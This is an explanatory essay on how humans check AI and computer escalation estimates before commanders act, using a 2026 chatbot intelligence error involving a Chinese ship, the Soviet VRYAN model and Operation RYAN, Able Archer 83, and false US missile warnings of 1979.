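# Who Checks AI Escalation Estimates Before Commanders Act

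## What escalation estimates are and what it means to check them

An escalation estimate is a judgement, often a probability or a score, of how likely a crisis is to turn into an attack, a wider war or the use of nuclear weapons. Commanders have long got such estimates from advisers, and military staffs now also get them from decision support systems. This kind of software dates from the 1970s, when, according to *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026), it relied on elaborate decision trees. An AI decision support system analyses data and gives a human decision-maker assessments, forecasts or recommended actions, but does not itself act. Someone has to decide whether to believe the output. In a crisis between nuclear powers that decision may be irreversible, so it matters who examined the estimate first and what they were able to examine.

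In a hypothetical case, a screen in a regional headquarters shows a 70% chance that a hostile state will fire missiles at a nearby air base within six hours. The software also ranks three possible responses: striking the launchers before they fire, dispersing the aircraft and raising air defences, or privately warning the other government.

The example is plausible. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation concerned with the laws of war, describes a battlefield version in its observations on Arthur Holland Michel's report *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, which the ICRC published. In that version, software assigns 85% confidence to a vehicle being an enemy tank and recommends hitting it with long-range artillery. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026) write in *Beyond Targeting* that such a system can highlight unusual adversary behaviour for a senior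 regional commander, assess the risk and suggest ways to mitigate or deter it. Vendors claim more. Fortune (2024) quoted the chief executive of Rhombus Power, an AI company, on "the ability to predict what your adversaries are likely to do", but this is a seller's claim, not a test result.

A forecast of a missile attack depends on what other people will decide, whereas a warning concerns a physical event that is already happening. Satellites can detect the heat of a launch, radar can detect the missile in flight, and other instruments can look for the same event. A warning also predicts where the missile will land, but that prediction follows from ballistics, and *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) exempts predictions of that sort from the extra scrutiny it recommends for others.

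The ranked responses make up an option set, the list of possible actions put before a commander, whether staff officers or software drafted it. An option set includes predictions of how the enemy will answer each move. Its ranking also reflects a judgment about what matters more, such as saving the aircraft or improving the chance of avoiding a war. A commander can accept the 70% and still think the ranking badly wrong, but it isn't sensible to accept the ranking without examining the 70%, since a first strike on the launchers is a disaster if no attack was coming. Commercial products tend to combine these functions. Probasco and colleagues sort the tasks into awareness, planning and prediction, and find that vendors often advertise a single system for several of them.

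### From the sensor to the commander

Outsiders know the American missile warning process only in outline, as much of the detail is secret. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, describe how satellites, ground radars and aircraft send data to command centres, where processing units search for signs of a launch. A heat signature or ballistic track above a preset threshold triggers an automatic alert, but only if at least two independent sensor systems have detected the threat. The alert goes to a hub such as the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon, where senior officials compare it with other sources before deciding what to do next. Other software in the command centres presents decision options and their consequences to the leadership, which for nuclear weapons means the president. The people, procedures, facilities and equipment involved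 are together called nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3.

A forecast of attack follows a less fixed route, and more people handle it. In *AI Decision Support Systems*, Rosen and Anderson-Samways work through a similar case involving targeting. Analysts have the software combine intercepted communications, satellite images and social media posts, and it returns a ranked list of targets with confidence levels and sources. A targeting analyst picks one and requests ways to strike it. When the target prepares to move, the analyst requests new options, but the only munition within reach has a larger blast. The analyst, the commander and a military lawyer then weigh the risk to civilians against the risk of losing the target. If a forecast replaces the target list, a person could step in at roughly the following points.

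| Who | What they have in front of them | What they could check |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor operators and intelligence collectors | Heat detections, radar tracks, intercepts, images | Whether the equipment is working; whether a different kind of source agrees |
| Analysts | A fused picture or a draft report | The original reports behind the conclusion |
| Operations staff | The forecast and the ranked responses | The premises, the missing options, the assumed enemy reply |
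| Legal and political advisers | A proposed action | Its lawfulness and consequences; where the facts came from |
| Commander or head of state | A short briefing | Who has checked what, and who disagrees |

An estimate can lose its supporting evidence as it passes from analyst to commander. The analyst can see whether the 70% rests on three intercepts or one, but the commander may see only the 70%. The ICRC observes that when software merges several steps of analysis into one output, the user may have little left to decide except whether to rely on the system.

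In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, an unchecked AI claim nearly led US forces to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East. Lillis and Cohen (2026) disclosed the incident for CNN in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. A report had circulated across the US military that the ship was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. According to the summary in Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*, an analyst at Special Operations Command had put intelligence about the ship's manifest into a chatbot, which combined open sources with classified signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the findings into a standard intelligence report. Armed personnel were preparing to board, and aircraft were already in the air, when officials looked at the report more closely and found the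 error. They called the operation off, according to NDTV's *How A Faulty AI Report "Almost Started A War" Between US, China*.

The story calls for some caution because it comes from four anonymous sources, and the Pentagon did not respond to CNN's request for comment. If it is accurate, the second use of AI may have done as much harm as the first, because it made a chatbot's conclusion look like a document that officers are used to trusting. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who now directs a wargaming programme at Stanford's Hoover Institution, told Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, that bad intelligence officers had always failed to question their sources, but that AI makes it easier to feel confident while seeing less of where the data came from. Hindustan Times' *How AI 'almost started a war' between US and China* reports,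 citing CNN, that intelligence experts see no single set of standards for how the United States verifies what these tools produce.

### Verification, validation, legal review and authorisation

Verification means checking a particular output against evidence or reasoning that does not depend on the system that produced it. For the 70% forecast, an analyst might read the intercepts, find out whether the launchers have left their garrison, and look for a satellite image the software never received. Asking the same chatbot whether it is sure is not verification. Using a second model that works from the same reports is not much better, since any error in the reports will affect both.

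Validation means testing a system before use to see whether it performs well enough for its purpose. It measures performance over many cases, so a system that passed its tests can still be wrong in a particular case, for example because a data feed is out of date. Probasco and colleagues cite research showing that, except for those based on physics, few tactical or operational models have been adequately validated, and commanders receive models that haven't been. Verification therefore often has to provide assurance that validation should have provided.

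A legal review is a separate check of whether a proposed action is lawful, for instance whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive. The ICRC insists that humans must make this judgement, and says that a person who relies solely on one software output is unlikely to have met the duty to assess all available information. The law therefore encourages verification, but a lawyer who takes the damage estimate from the same software that proposed the strike has no independent view of the facts. Lawyers can also review the tool itself, and Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Pentagon to make such reviews mandatory.

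"Human in the loop" requires only authorisation, meaning that a person must approve an action before it happens. It does not specify what that person must check. In March 2026 Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, wrote that humans "will always make final decisions on what to shoot", which Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco quote at the start of their paper. He could keep that promise without anyone opening the reports behind a recommendation. People were in the loop throughout the incident with the Chinese ship.

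Several critics argue that requiring human approval is not enough. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told a congressional hearing that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control", as quoted in Military Times' *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026). *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026) calls the phrase "human in the loop" too thin, and asks for systems that let staff reject outputs and trace them to their data, and that automatically send doubtful cases to a higher level of review. On nuclear weapons, the Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that human launch authority is still a broad political principle that needs operational safeguards. The main Pentagon directive on autonomy, Directive 3000.09, gives little help here because it covers weapons systems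 and, as Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out, does not extend to software that ranks courses of action for a commander.

Approval still has value because people can stop an operation that has to wait for them, as they did in the case of the ship. The rule gives the person approving the operation an opportunity to check, which they may or may not use.

### Trusting the machine too much or too little

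One reason for not using it is automation bias, which means relying on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants. People show this bias when they follow a machine's bad advice or miss something because the machine did not flag it. Keating considers the ship report a textbook example. That seems likely, though no published account gives the analyst's reasoning, and haste would have produced the same document.

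The opposite fault is algorithm aversion, which means rejecting machine advice that is correct, or at least more reliable than one's own judgement. An officer who dismisses every alarming forecast will usually be right, but will also dismiss the forecast that correctly warns of escalation. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares the two tendencies in cadets at the United States Military Academy and in the general public. Because correcting one tendency can worsen the other, a general instruction to be sceptical of the software is of limited use, and officers need to know how far to trust each estimate.

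A large part of checking probability estimates is measuring their calibration, the agreement between the stated probabilities and how often the predicted events happen. A system is well calibrated at 70% if, over the many occasions when it gave that figure, the event followed about seven times in ten. A single case provides almost no evidence of calibration, because a forecast that gives a 70% chance of escalation within six hours also gives a 30% chance that none will occur.

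### Why intentions are harder to check than targets

Ten forecasts are hardly enough to distinguish a well-calibrated system from an overconfident one. Suppose a system has issued ten separate 70% forecasts of attack. If they are well calibrated, between five and nine attacks will follow about nine times in ten. If the true chance on each occasion was only 50%, the count would still fall in that range about six times in ten. A headquarters facing one particular adversary may not collect even ten such forecasts in a generation. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, notes more broadly that data about war are scarce, and suggests that traditional intelligence methods can be more valuable than a trained model because they take in more context. Target identification software is easier to check, because armies have many photographs of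 tanks and can test the software on vehicles whose identity they already know.

The vehicle also either is or is not a tank, and a drone can check from the other side, although camouflage and decoys make this hard in practice. But the leader who might order the missile attack may not have decided yet, in which case no sensor, however good, could detect the decision. Probasco and colleagues compare such questions to predicting an opponent's next move in rock, paper, scissors, where some of the uncertainty is irreducible.

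The ICRC warns that adversaries will deliberately behave in deceptive ways that quickly make training data obsolete. A government that suspects that its rival's software counts launcher movements can move launchers for show, or keep them still until the last moment.

Acting on the forecast also makes it harder to check. The commander needs P(L | no response), the chance of a launch (L) within the six hours if the base does nothing, and the corresponding chance under each response on the list. Checkers will see only one outcome, under whichever response the commander chose. If the aircraft disperse and no missiles come, there may never have been going to be an attack, or the enemy may have given up because the target had gone. If the commander strikes first and missiles follow, the forecast looks correct, but the strike may have provoked the launch. Only doing nothing would give a clean test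 of the 70%, and no commander will leave aircraft on the runway to test a forecast. The screen in the example also doesn't make clear whether its 70% assumes that the base does nothing, so a checker could reasonably ask that first.

A checker can therefore examine mainly what the forecast is based on, such as whether the launchers have moved, how often they have moved before without firing, and whether the summary reports the key intercept accurately. Software may help with some of this. Agahi (2026) notes in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* that AI could improve how early-warning systems verify information as well as how they process it, and Probasco and colleagues mention REASON, an American intelligence research programme that aims to build tools to challenge analysts' conclusions. Such a tool counts as verification only to the extent that it draws on something other than the system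 being checked.

### Four questions for every case

The ICRC's conditions for using these systems properly amount to asking whether the checker had time, independent evidence, technical knowledge, and the authority to object. These four questions can be asked about any case, old or new.

The software is meant to save time, which makes it harder to find time to check its estimates. Holland Michel reports estimates that target analysis that once took hours could take minutes, and work that took minutes could take seconds. Six hours is long compared with a missile's flight time, but it helps only if staff spend some of it checking the forecast rather than all of it preparing the first response on the list.

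Two pieces of evidence are independent when they would be wrong for different reasons. An infrared satellite and a ground radar, for example, rarely suffer the same fault at the same moment. Two intelligence reports based on the same intercept are not independent, because an error in the intercept would affect both.

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) distinguishes domain experts, who can judge whether an output is accurate, from oversight experts, who are trained to detect AI failures. A regional analyst may know that the hostile state exercises its launchers every autumn, but it takes a technical specialist, someone who knows how the system, its sensors or its data work, to say that the estimate tends to jump whenever a certain feed drops out. Few people know both things, and the specialist may well be unavailable at night.

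Authority means that an objection has some effect. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) describes a civilian model from air traffic control, in which a controller can accept, change or override the software's recommendation, ask pilots or supervisors to confirm it, switch off some functions when the risk is high, or call technical support. A staff captain who doubts the 70% needs comparable powers, at least the right to hold the recommendation back until somebody answers the doubt.

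A failure on any one of the four can make the other three useless. The officials who stopped the boarding of the Chinese ship evidently had a little time, and they or someone they could reach had the authority to call the aircraft back. CNN's sources did not explain whether the officials had independent evidence about the cargo or simply noticed that the report had come from a chatbot.

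## The KGB computer model that scored the risk of an American attack

In 1979 the KGB, the Soviet security and intelligence service, began running a computer model to warn the country's leaders when the United States might be tempted to launch a surprise nuclear attack. The KGB called it VRYAN, a Russian acronym for "surprise nuclear missile attack". The model scored Soviet strength relative to American strength, and analysts inferred a greater danger of attack as the score fell.

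The fullest public account of the model is *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a report by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel that advises the American president on intelligence. The Board read hundreds of documents and held more than 75 interviews with American and British officials. The US government declassified most of the report in 2015, but many of the sources remain secret. The Board had no access to the model's individual data elements, and it qualifies many details with "reportedly".

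### From 40,000 inputs to one number

KGB analysts assumed that the United States might attack if it gained decisive overall superiority, and the model was meant to detect when that superiority was approaching. In the late 1970s, the KGB reportedly told the Politburo, the Soviet Union's ruling committee, that it could no longer assess the balance between the two countries without such a tool, and the Politburo approved the idea.

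Military and economic specialists built a database of 40,000 weighted elements, reportedly taken from the military, political and economic factors they thought had decided the Second World War. The State Planning Committee supplied classified figures on the state budget, the labour force, natural resources and currency reserves. About 200 KGB employees entered new data, with help from prominent economists and military experts. The software recalculated the balance continually, and the KGB reportedly sent the results to the Politburo once a month.

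A weight determines how far each element moves the total. The Board gives neither the weights nor the formula, but the simplest arithmetic that fits its description is a ratio of two weighted sums:

S = 100 × (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + …) / (w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + …)

Here s₁ and u₁ are the Soviet and American figures for one element, and w₁ is that element's weight. The United States always scores 100, and the Soviet score S measures how far behind the Soviet Union is.

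| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 100 | The United States, by definition |
| 70 | A desirable margin for the Soviet Union |
| 60 | Safe against an American first strike |
| 45 | The Soviet score reported by 1984 |
| 40 | The critical threshold |

The Board reports that some people in the KGB had at first expected technological progress to improve the Soviet position, but that the score had fallen to 45 by 1984. It gives no score for any earlier year. If the score had fallen below 40, the KGB and the military leadership would have told the political leadership that they could not guarantee the country's security. The Board also repeats a claim that the Soviet Union would have launched a pre-emptive attack within a few weeks of the score falling below 40, but the declassified text conceals who made the claim. The Board found no evidence that the model was linked to operational plans or that the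 Politburo had prepared contingency plans around it.

Under the simple formula, the score can fall a long way without anyone preparing for war. If the score starts at 60 and Soviet power stays constant, a one-third increase in American power lowers it to 45. In the early 1980s the United States was rearming while the Soviet economy struggled, so a falling score may have accurately measured relative strength. It was not evidence that the United States had decided to attack, because that inference came entirely from the premise, which the 40,000 elements did not test.

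There were reasons to doubt the premise. The United States had held a nuclear monopoly until 1949 without attacking the Soviet Union. Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, the chief of the Soviet General Staff, wrote in September 1983 that a defender would always keep enough weapons to inflict "unacceptable damage" in return. The Board cites American simulations in which, after a surprise attack, Soviet forces could deliver only about a quarter of the 6,100 warheads they needed for their wartime objectives. It uses them to show how vulnerable the Soviets must have felt, but a quarter of 6,100 is still about 1,500 warheads, which would deter almost any attacker.

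The inputs could be wrong too. Warsaw Pact sources put the range of the American Pershing II missile at 2,500 km, enough to hit the Moscow area from West Germany within minutes. Its actual range was 1,800 km, too short to reach Moscow from there. It is unknown whether the wrong figure went into the database, but a missile specialist would have had good reason to check it. Nobody could check the thresholds against outcomes, since there had never been an American attack.

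### How the KGB collected its warning signs

The model could show weakness, but the KGB depended on its officers abroad for signs that Washington had decided to exploit it. In May 1981 Yuri Andropov, then the KGB's chairman, told a conference in Moscow that the new American administration was actively preparing for war. There he launched a collection effort, Operation RYAN, named with the model's acronym minus the word for "surprise". According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the KGB had in effect already concluded that a Western first strike was likely and sent its officers to find supporting facts.

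Andropov gave a special institute within the KGB until November 1981 to work out what those facts might be. The institute asked for more time but did not get it, and some field officers blamed the deadline for badly conceived requirements. By February 1983 the KGB's London residency, its station in the Soviet embassy, had a list of seven immediate and thirteen longer-term tasks. Officers were to estimate blood bank supplies, watch the places where leaders would make nuclear decisions, and monitor the heads of churches and banks. They had to report every two weeks, even if they had found nothing new.

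Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was spying for Britain, revealed the list. He published only the first page in facsimile, but KGB annual reports and files from other Eastern Bloc services support his account of the operation. *Forecasting Nuclear War*, by Schaefer, Jones and Fischer, introduces a large set of such files from the Stasi, East Germany's security ministry.

The KGB kept adding signs to watch for. In October 1983 its head of foreign intelligence, Vladimir Kryuchkov, spoke of seven binders of possible indicators. An East German copy of the KGB's *Indicators to Recognize Adversarial Preparations for a Surprise Nuclear Missile Attack* (1984) is 40 pages long. The catalogue eventually contained 292 indicators, covering politics, the military, intelligence services, civil defence and the economy. One concerned the treatment of the most important documents at the US National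 Archives, and others activity around Washington offices, including the White House parking lot.

The KGB also created 300 new posts for the operation, according to Unredacted (2014), the blog of the National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents. By the summer of 1984, about 50 officers were working in a new division that monitored the indicators. The KGB had trouble finding qualified people for the remaining posts.

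Schaefer's co-authors disagree about the quality of the catalogue. Nate Jones, of the National Security Archive, thinks the full version makes the programme look more rational than Gordievsky's shorter list did. It included new procedures for transmitting nuclear orders, for example, and officers identified the aircraft from which a president would command a nuclear war. Benjamin Fischer, a retired CIA officer, finds the whole approach anachronistic. Some indicators, such as the mass slaughter of cattle, reflected how the Warsaw Pact would have prepared for a long war. With 292 items, the list could include both sensible indicators and useless ones. The bigger problem is that nobody seems to have decided how many signs, or which ones, would amount to a warning. Fischer found no evidence that the two services had ranked the indicators or given them numerical weights.

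That is hard to reconcile with a model of 40,000 weighted elements. The most likely explanation is that the score and the catalogue were separate, with the score measuring the balance of power and the catalogue tracking preparations, though the Board says residency reports went into "the data base" without explaining how they affected the score. Gordievsky said a similar model was in the Ministry of Defence, not the KGB. Stasi files also mention software problems that apparently no one ever solved, so the system may have worked less smoothly than the Board's description suggests.

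### Why more reports did not mean more evidence

None of the London officers who worked on the political reporting for RYAN believed an attack was imminent, and two of them told their chief that Moscow was mistaken. But the officers kept sending alarming material. Gordievsky called this a vicious circle in which Moscow required alarming information, was frightened by what it received and demanded more.

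In March 1984 the residency reported a cruise missile exercise at Greenham Common, an air base in southern England. The story came from a British newspaper but reached Moscow as a top-priority cable marked "of strategic importance". A junior officer sent another urgent message after listening to a BBC report. When the residency passed on news of a local campaign for blood donors, which matched an item on the list, Moscow singled out the report for praise.

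A short calculation shows how the reporting rules weakened the evidence. Suppose the chance of an attack is 1%, and an officer who is free to judge is three times as likely to report a certain sign if NATO is preparing to attack as if it is not. Five independent reports multiply the odds by 3 five times, or by 243 in total, which raises them from 1:99 to about 2.5:1, a probability of about 71%. If all five reports come from the same newspaper story, they should multiply the odds by 3 only once, and the probability is about 3%. If officers must send the report whatever they think, they are equally likely to send it whether or not NATO is preparing to attack, so the probability stays at 1% however many reports arrive.

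Staff in Moscow could not easily tell these situations apart. KGB field reports usually omitted specific sources, so a reader could not see that a cable came from a newspaper, and the officers in London did not pass on their doubts. Agreement between allied services added little evidence, because the KGB insisted that the East German catalogue conform strictly to its own. A report from East Berlin might therefore repeat Moscow's assumptions.

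Diplomats might have offered a different view, but the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, signed an unprecedented cable instructing ambassadors not to interfere with the intelligence services' work. The best independent evidence came from KGB and Stasi agents inside NATO headquarters, who supplied detailed knowledge of the alliance's "crisis management" system. NATO had designed the system to warn of a Warsaw Pact attack, but according to Fischer, the two services declared that it could also be used for an attack. Even evidence of defensive planning therefore counted as a sign of a possible NATO attack.

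The KGB had time to check its alarming reports, since it ran the operation for years and reported monthly. Its staff could have traced one such report a month back to its original source, but they used the time to gather more reports.

### The doubts of Wolf and Shapkin

In August 1984 Markus Wolf, the head of East German foreign intelligence, held several days of talks with Lev Shapkin, a deputy head of the KGB's foreign intelligence directorate. Shapkin told him that the indicators needed to be more precise, complained of "the problem of not getting deceived", and called "clear-headedness about the entire RYAN complex" a "mandatory requirement". Wolf added that the services needed to know the actual situation and that someone had to keep assessing whether events amounted to a crisis.

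Jones takes this as a sign that both men feared a false warning could provoke a pre-emptive Soviet strike. That may be so, but the quoted remarks could also reflect a more ordinary worry about bad intelligence. Fischer sees only a passing reference to false conclusions and thinks neither service ever fully dealt with the problem.

Wolf was also sceptical of the computing side. He wrote that Soviet experience showed a danger that plans for computer applications would never materialise. He had high rank, long experience, and agents in the West whose reports contradicted the idea that NATO was bent on aggression, which is most of what a checker needs. But he sent his account of the talks, *Stasi Note on Meeting with KGB Experts on the RYAN Problem* (Wolf, 1984), to only three recipients, all in East Berlin, under the heading "Privately!". Six months later his minister, Erich Mielke, made the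 search for signs of a surprise attack an absolute priority for the whole ministry. Wolf organised the work. In his memoirs he called it a burdensome waste of time and said that the orders were no more open to discussion than any others.

### How far Soviet leaders believed it

The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board concluded that leading figures in Moscow genuinely feared an American first strike. Its best evidence is a set of costly measures that were often taken in secret, which makes it less likely that they were meant to impress an opponent. Over several years, the Soviet navy cut the time that submarines on duty needed to launch their missiles from four hours to about 20 minutes. In 1984 the Politburo kept army trucks away from the harvest for the first time since 1968.

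The Board also conjectured that a numerical model would have appealed to these leaders because almost all of them had trained as engineers. It says that how far VRYAN influenced the Politburo "is not clear". In a 1988 estimate, American intelligence agencies judged it only possible that the model's results had added to the sense of urgency at KGB headquarters.

Other evidence suggests the leaders were less frightened than their cables implied. In 1981 Andropov told Mielke privately that the Americans were preparing for war but "not willing to start a war". He thought they wanted enough superiority to put the Soviet Union in checkmate without fighting, but added that he might be wrong. At a Politburo meeting in May 1983, Gromyko said that the Americans would not dare to use nuclear missiles without sufficient reason, and that their allies would hold them back. Fischer concludes the Soviets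 were nervous but not terrified. Vadim Bakatin, the KGB's last chairman, later dismissed the whole operation as a sort of window dressing.

Leaders can take precautions against an attack they doubt is coming, so Gromyko's remark does not refute the submarine evidence. The timing, however, is evidence against the idea that the score itself drove policy. By 1984 the score stood at 45, only five points above the critical threshold, and the Board reports no recovery. Yet the fear began to subside that autumn, which the Board attributes mainly to two causes: the expected attack never came, and several of the most suspicious leaders departed.

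### Able Archer 83

From 7 to 11 November 1983, NATO held Able Archer 83, the annual exercise in which its headquarters practised the release of nuclear weapons. The 1983 version used new release procedures and simulated moving NATO's forces from normal readiness through each stage of alert to a general alert. The Board also heard that some American aircraft had taxied out of their hangars carrying realistic dummy warheads. Soviet war planners had long assumed that a NATO attack would begin under cover of an exercise.

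The Soviet reaction went well beyond the usual monitoring. Air units in East Germany and Poland went on alert. From 4 to 10 November the Soviet air forces suspended all flights except intelligence missions, probably to keep as many aircraft as possible ready for combat. Helicopters carried nuclear weapons from storage to the units that would use them. Gordievsky says that on 8 or 9 November KGB headquarters also sent its Western European residencies an urgent telegram about a supposed alert at American bases. No one has released the text, and Jones points out that Gordievsky is the only source for the telegram.

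An exercise is much harder to judge than a missile warning, like the one the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov judged false that September, because preparations for an exercise and for an attack look similar. Dmitry Ustinov, the Soviet defence minister, acknowledged this problem in *Pravda* on 19 November, according to History News Network.

Some historians regard the episode as the most dangerous of the Cold War after the Cuban missile crisis. The Board believed that some Soviet forces were preparing to pre-empt or counterattack a NATO strike, and wrote that the United States may have put relations "on a hair trigger". Doubts about the danger rest largely on the absence of wider Soviet preparations. American intelligence saw no general mobilisation, the pause in flying coincided with a Soviet holiday, and the heightened readiness seemed confined to selected air units. Analysts argued in 1984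 that a government expecting an attack would have done more. Some intelligence officials later told the Board, reasonably, that a government that feared an attack but did not want to provoke one might have done exactly what the Soviets did.

There is therefore good evidence that the Soviets took serious precautions, but little that Moscow was close to striking first. Nothing released so far connects the alert to VRYAN's score. The KGB's RYAN report for November 1983, which might resolve some of these questions, has not become public. Four years later, the KGB's *About Results of Intelligence Activities to Note Indicators* (1987) covered the exercise's successor as one item in a routine monthly summary.

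Lieutenant General Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief for US air forces in Europe, learned of the Soviet air alert and recommended against raising American readiness. The Board considered his recommendation fortunate but uninformed, because nobody had told him that Moscow might fear an attack. Had he recommended the standard precaution of raising readiness, Soviet officers would have seen American forces going on alert during an exercise they were already suspicious of.

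### The American estimates and the Board's remedy

American analysts made the opposite mistake from the KGB's. In two national estimates, in May and August 1984, they wrote that Soviet leaders did not perceive "a genuine danger of imminent conflict" with the United States, and they attributed the talk of war to propaganda. Yet in the May estimate they also admitted that they had inadequate information about the Soviet leadership's thinking.

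The Board called this single-outcome forecasting. The analysts had defended one strong interpretation by explaining away the facts that did not fit it. Once, they apparently assumed that Soviet units on which they had no information had not raised their readiness. They were also prone to mirror-imaging, the assumption that an adversary thinks as they do. American officials knew that their country was not planning a first strike and found it hard to imagine that Moscow could believe otherwise. The KGB's analysts had likewise assumed that NATO would use Soviet methods when they chose their indicators.

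The national intelligence officer for warning, whose job was to look for signs of war, thought the draft of the August estimate was too categorical. Procedure did not allow him to comment in the estimate, so he sent its drafter a memorandum, but the final version kept the same judgement. In June, his staff's list of unusual Soviet activities had reached President Reagan through the director of the CIA. Reagan reportedly called the events "really scary", but the official estimate did not change after that either.

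The Board wanted analysts to set out every major interpretation of the evidence and weight each one by the probability that it is correct and the harm to the United States if the country wrongly rejects it. The Board called this comparative risk assessment and asked only for rough figures, such as "slightly better than even". The table adds invented numbers to the three interpretations the Board suggested for 1984, with harm scored from 0 to 100.

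| Interpretation | Probability | Cost of wrongly rejecting it | Probability × cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet leaders are spreading propaganda | 0.55 | 5 | 2.75 |
| Soviet factions are exaggerating the threat for domestic reasons | 0.30 | 10 | 3 |
| Soviet leaders really fear a first strike | 0.15 | 100 | 15 |

An analyst who must choose one answer will choose propaganda. Multiplying the two weights, which the Board did not prescribe, puts genuine fear first by a factor of five, and it stays first until its probability falls to about 3%. The president doesn't have to believe the Soviets' fear is genuine to act on the possibility. He can have commanders warned about it and change the most provocative parts of an exercise, which would do little harm if the Soviets turn out to have been bluffing.

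The danger is that almost any fear can dominate a decision if the feared harm is rated high enough. The KGB could have defended RYAN this way, since missing a real attack would have been catastrophic. But the method also requires a rating for the harm of striking first against a harmless exercise. Suppose that during Able Archer a Soviet planner put the chance of a real attack at 1% and rated the harm of either mistake at 100. Assuming it was an exercise would then carry an expected harm of 1, and striking first would carry an expected harm of 99. The reasoning that justified caution in Washington would therefore have weighed heavily against a pre-emptive strike by Moscow.

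The costs are still judgements, and a staff that wants a particular answer can adjust them. But a commander who sees both columns can ask who chose the numbers, which is impossible with only a score of 45 or a flat statement that the Soviets are not afraid.

The Board expected such estimates only if policymakers insisted on them, and did not think reorganising the agencies would produce them. The agencies' handling of the reporting on VRYAN gave the Board little encouragement. When they finally accepted that reporting in 1988, they discussed it in a tightly restricted annex not written for policymakers, and the more widely circulated estimate that December repeated the old doubts.

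## False missile warnings in 1979, 1980 and 1983

A missile warning is easier to check than a score like VRYAN's, because satellites and radars can look for the missile itself. In 1979 and 1980 American officers used readings from those sensors to recognise several false warnings within minutes. The Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov had much less information in September 1983.

### Two kinds of sensor

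*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), by two senators who investigated the American alarms, describes a two-step check. Infrared satellites should detect a launch almost at once. Ground radars should pick up missiles fired from submarines within minutes, and land-based intercontinental missiles several minutes after launch. A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to arrive, and one fired from a submarine can take less.

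Dual phenomenology is the rule that two sensors detecting different physical effects should agree. A satellite can mistake a hot spot on the ground for a rocket motor, but no radar will track it towards North America. If a radar mistakes a falling piece of an old rocket for a warhead, there will be no launch flame for a satellite to detect.

The order in which sensors detect an apparent attack helps show whether it is real. In June 1978, a computer error at a radar called PARCS set off an alarm that lasted seven minutes. Colonel William Odom, military assistant to President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, pointed out in *Daily Report Item* (Odom, 1978) that an attack had been very unlikely from the start, because PARCS comes late in the detection sequence and should see an attack only near its end.

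Four command posts received missile warning data. The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint American and Canadian command, analysed the data inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado. It sent its results to the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon, to a backup centre in Maryland, and to Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles. The satellites and one type of radar also sent data directly to all four posts. The remaining sensors reported only to NORAD, so the other posts had to rely on NORAD's account of what those sensors had detected.

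When a signal looked doubtful, the posts held a conference by telephone. Hart and Goldwater counted the conferences from January 1979 to June 1980.

| Conference | Who took part | Number held |
|---|---|---|
| Missile display | Duty officers at the command posts | 3,703 routine, 147 for possible threats |
| Threat assessment | Senior officers as well, such as the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | 4 |
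| Missile attack | All senior leaders, including the president | None, then or earlier |

NORAD's commander decided whether the data indicated a threat, and NORAD told the other posts how confident it was in the warning. Air & Space Forces Magazine describes a routine in which the command director on duty first contacted the sensor sites.

Confidence that a radar was working did not show that a missile had been launched, because a working radar could be tracking some other object. At four in the morning on 3 October 1979, a West Coast radar reported "with high confidence" that a submarine's missile would land 150 nautical miles off Oregon. Odom (1979), in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, called it "chilling" to hear NORAD repeat that it had high confidence in the system while he wondered how to use the four or five minutes left. The radar had detected part of a rocket falling out of orbit.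 The Pentagon's duty officer considered bringing in Brzezinski and the defense secretary, but no second radar had confirmed the track and the predicted moment of impact was passing.

### The test data of 9 November 1979

Five weeks later a simulated Soviet attack appeared on NORAD's live warning display. Defense Secretary Harold Brown described the response in an account attached to *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, 1979). NORAD's staff could not tell at first that the attack was simulated, so they began their alerting and checking procedures. The system automatically sent the warning to command centres in the United States, Canada and Britain. At the Pentagon, the deputy director for operations called a threat assessment conference.

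Officers at SAC and the Pentagon received data directly from the sensors, which helped them find contradictions within 60 seconds. NORAD's staff began to notice inconsistencies after about a minute. Their display showed more than 200 missiles approaching from submarines, but the radars had detected none and the satellites showed no launches, though both systems were working normally.

The test data ran for three minutes, according to the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979*. Brown wrote that the conference conclusively judged the threat false in less than six minutes, while the Foundation says NORAD declared at eight minutes that it was confident there was no attack. The two figures may time different events, since the officers on the call could have agreed before NORAD's formal declaration.

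According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), NORAD launched ten fighters, and the aircraft from which a president would direct a nuclear war took off without him. Some later accounts describe a larger response. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, says missile crews went on the highest alert and bomber crews boarded their aircraft. Brown told Carter that no American nuclear forces had gone to a higher state of alert. Although he had a motive to play the incident down, his version is more credible because he was writing a top secret account for a president who could have checked it.

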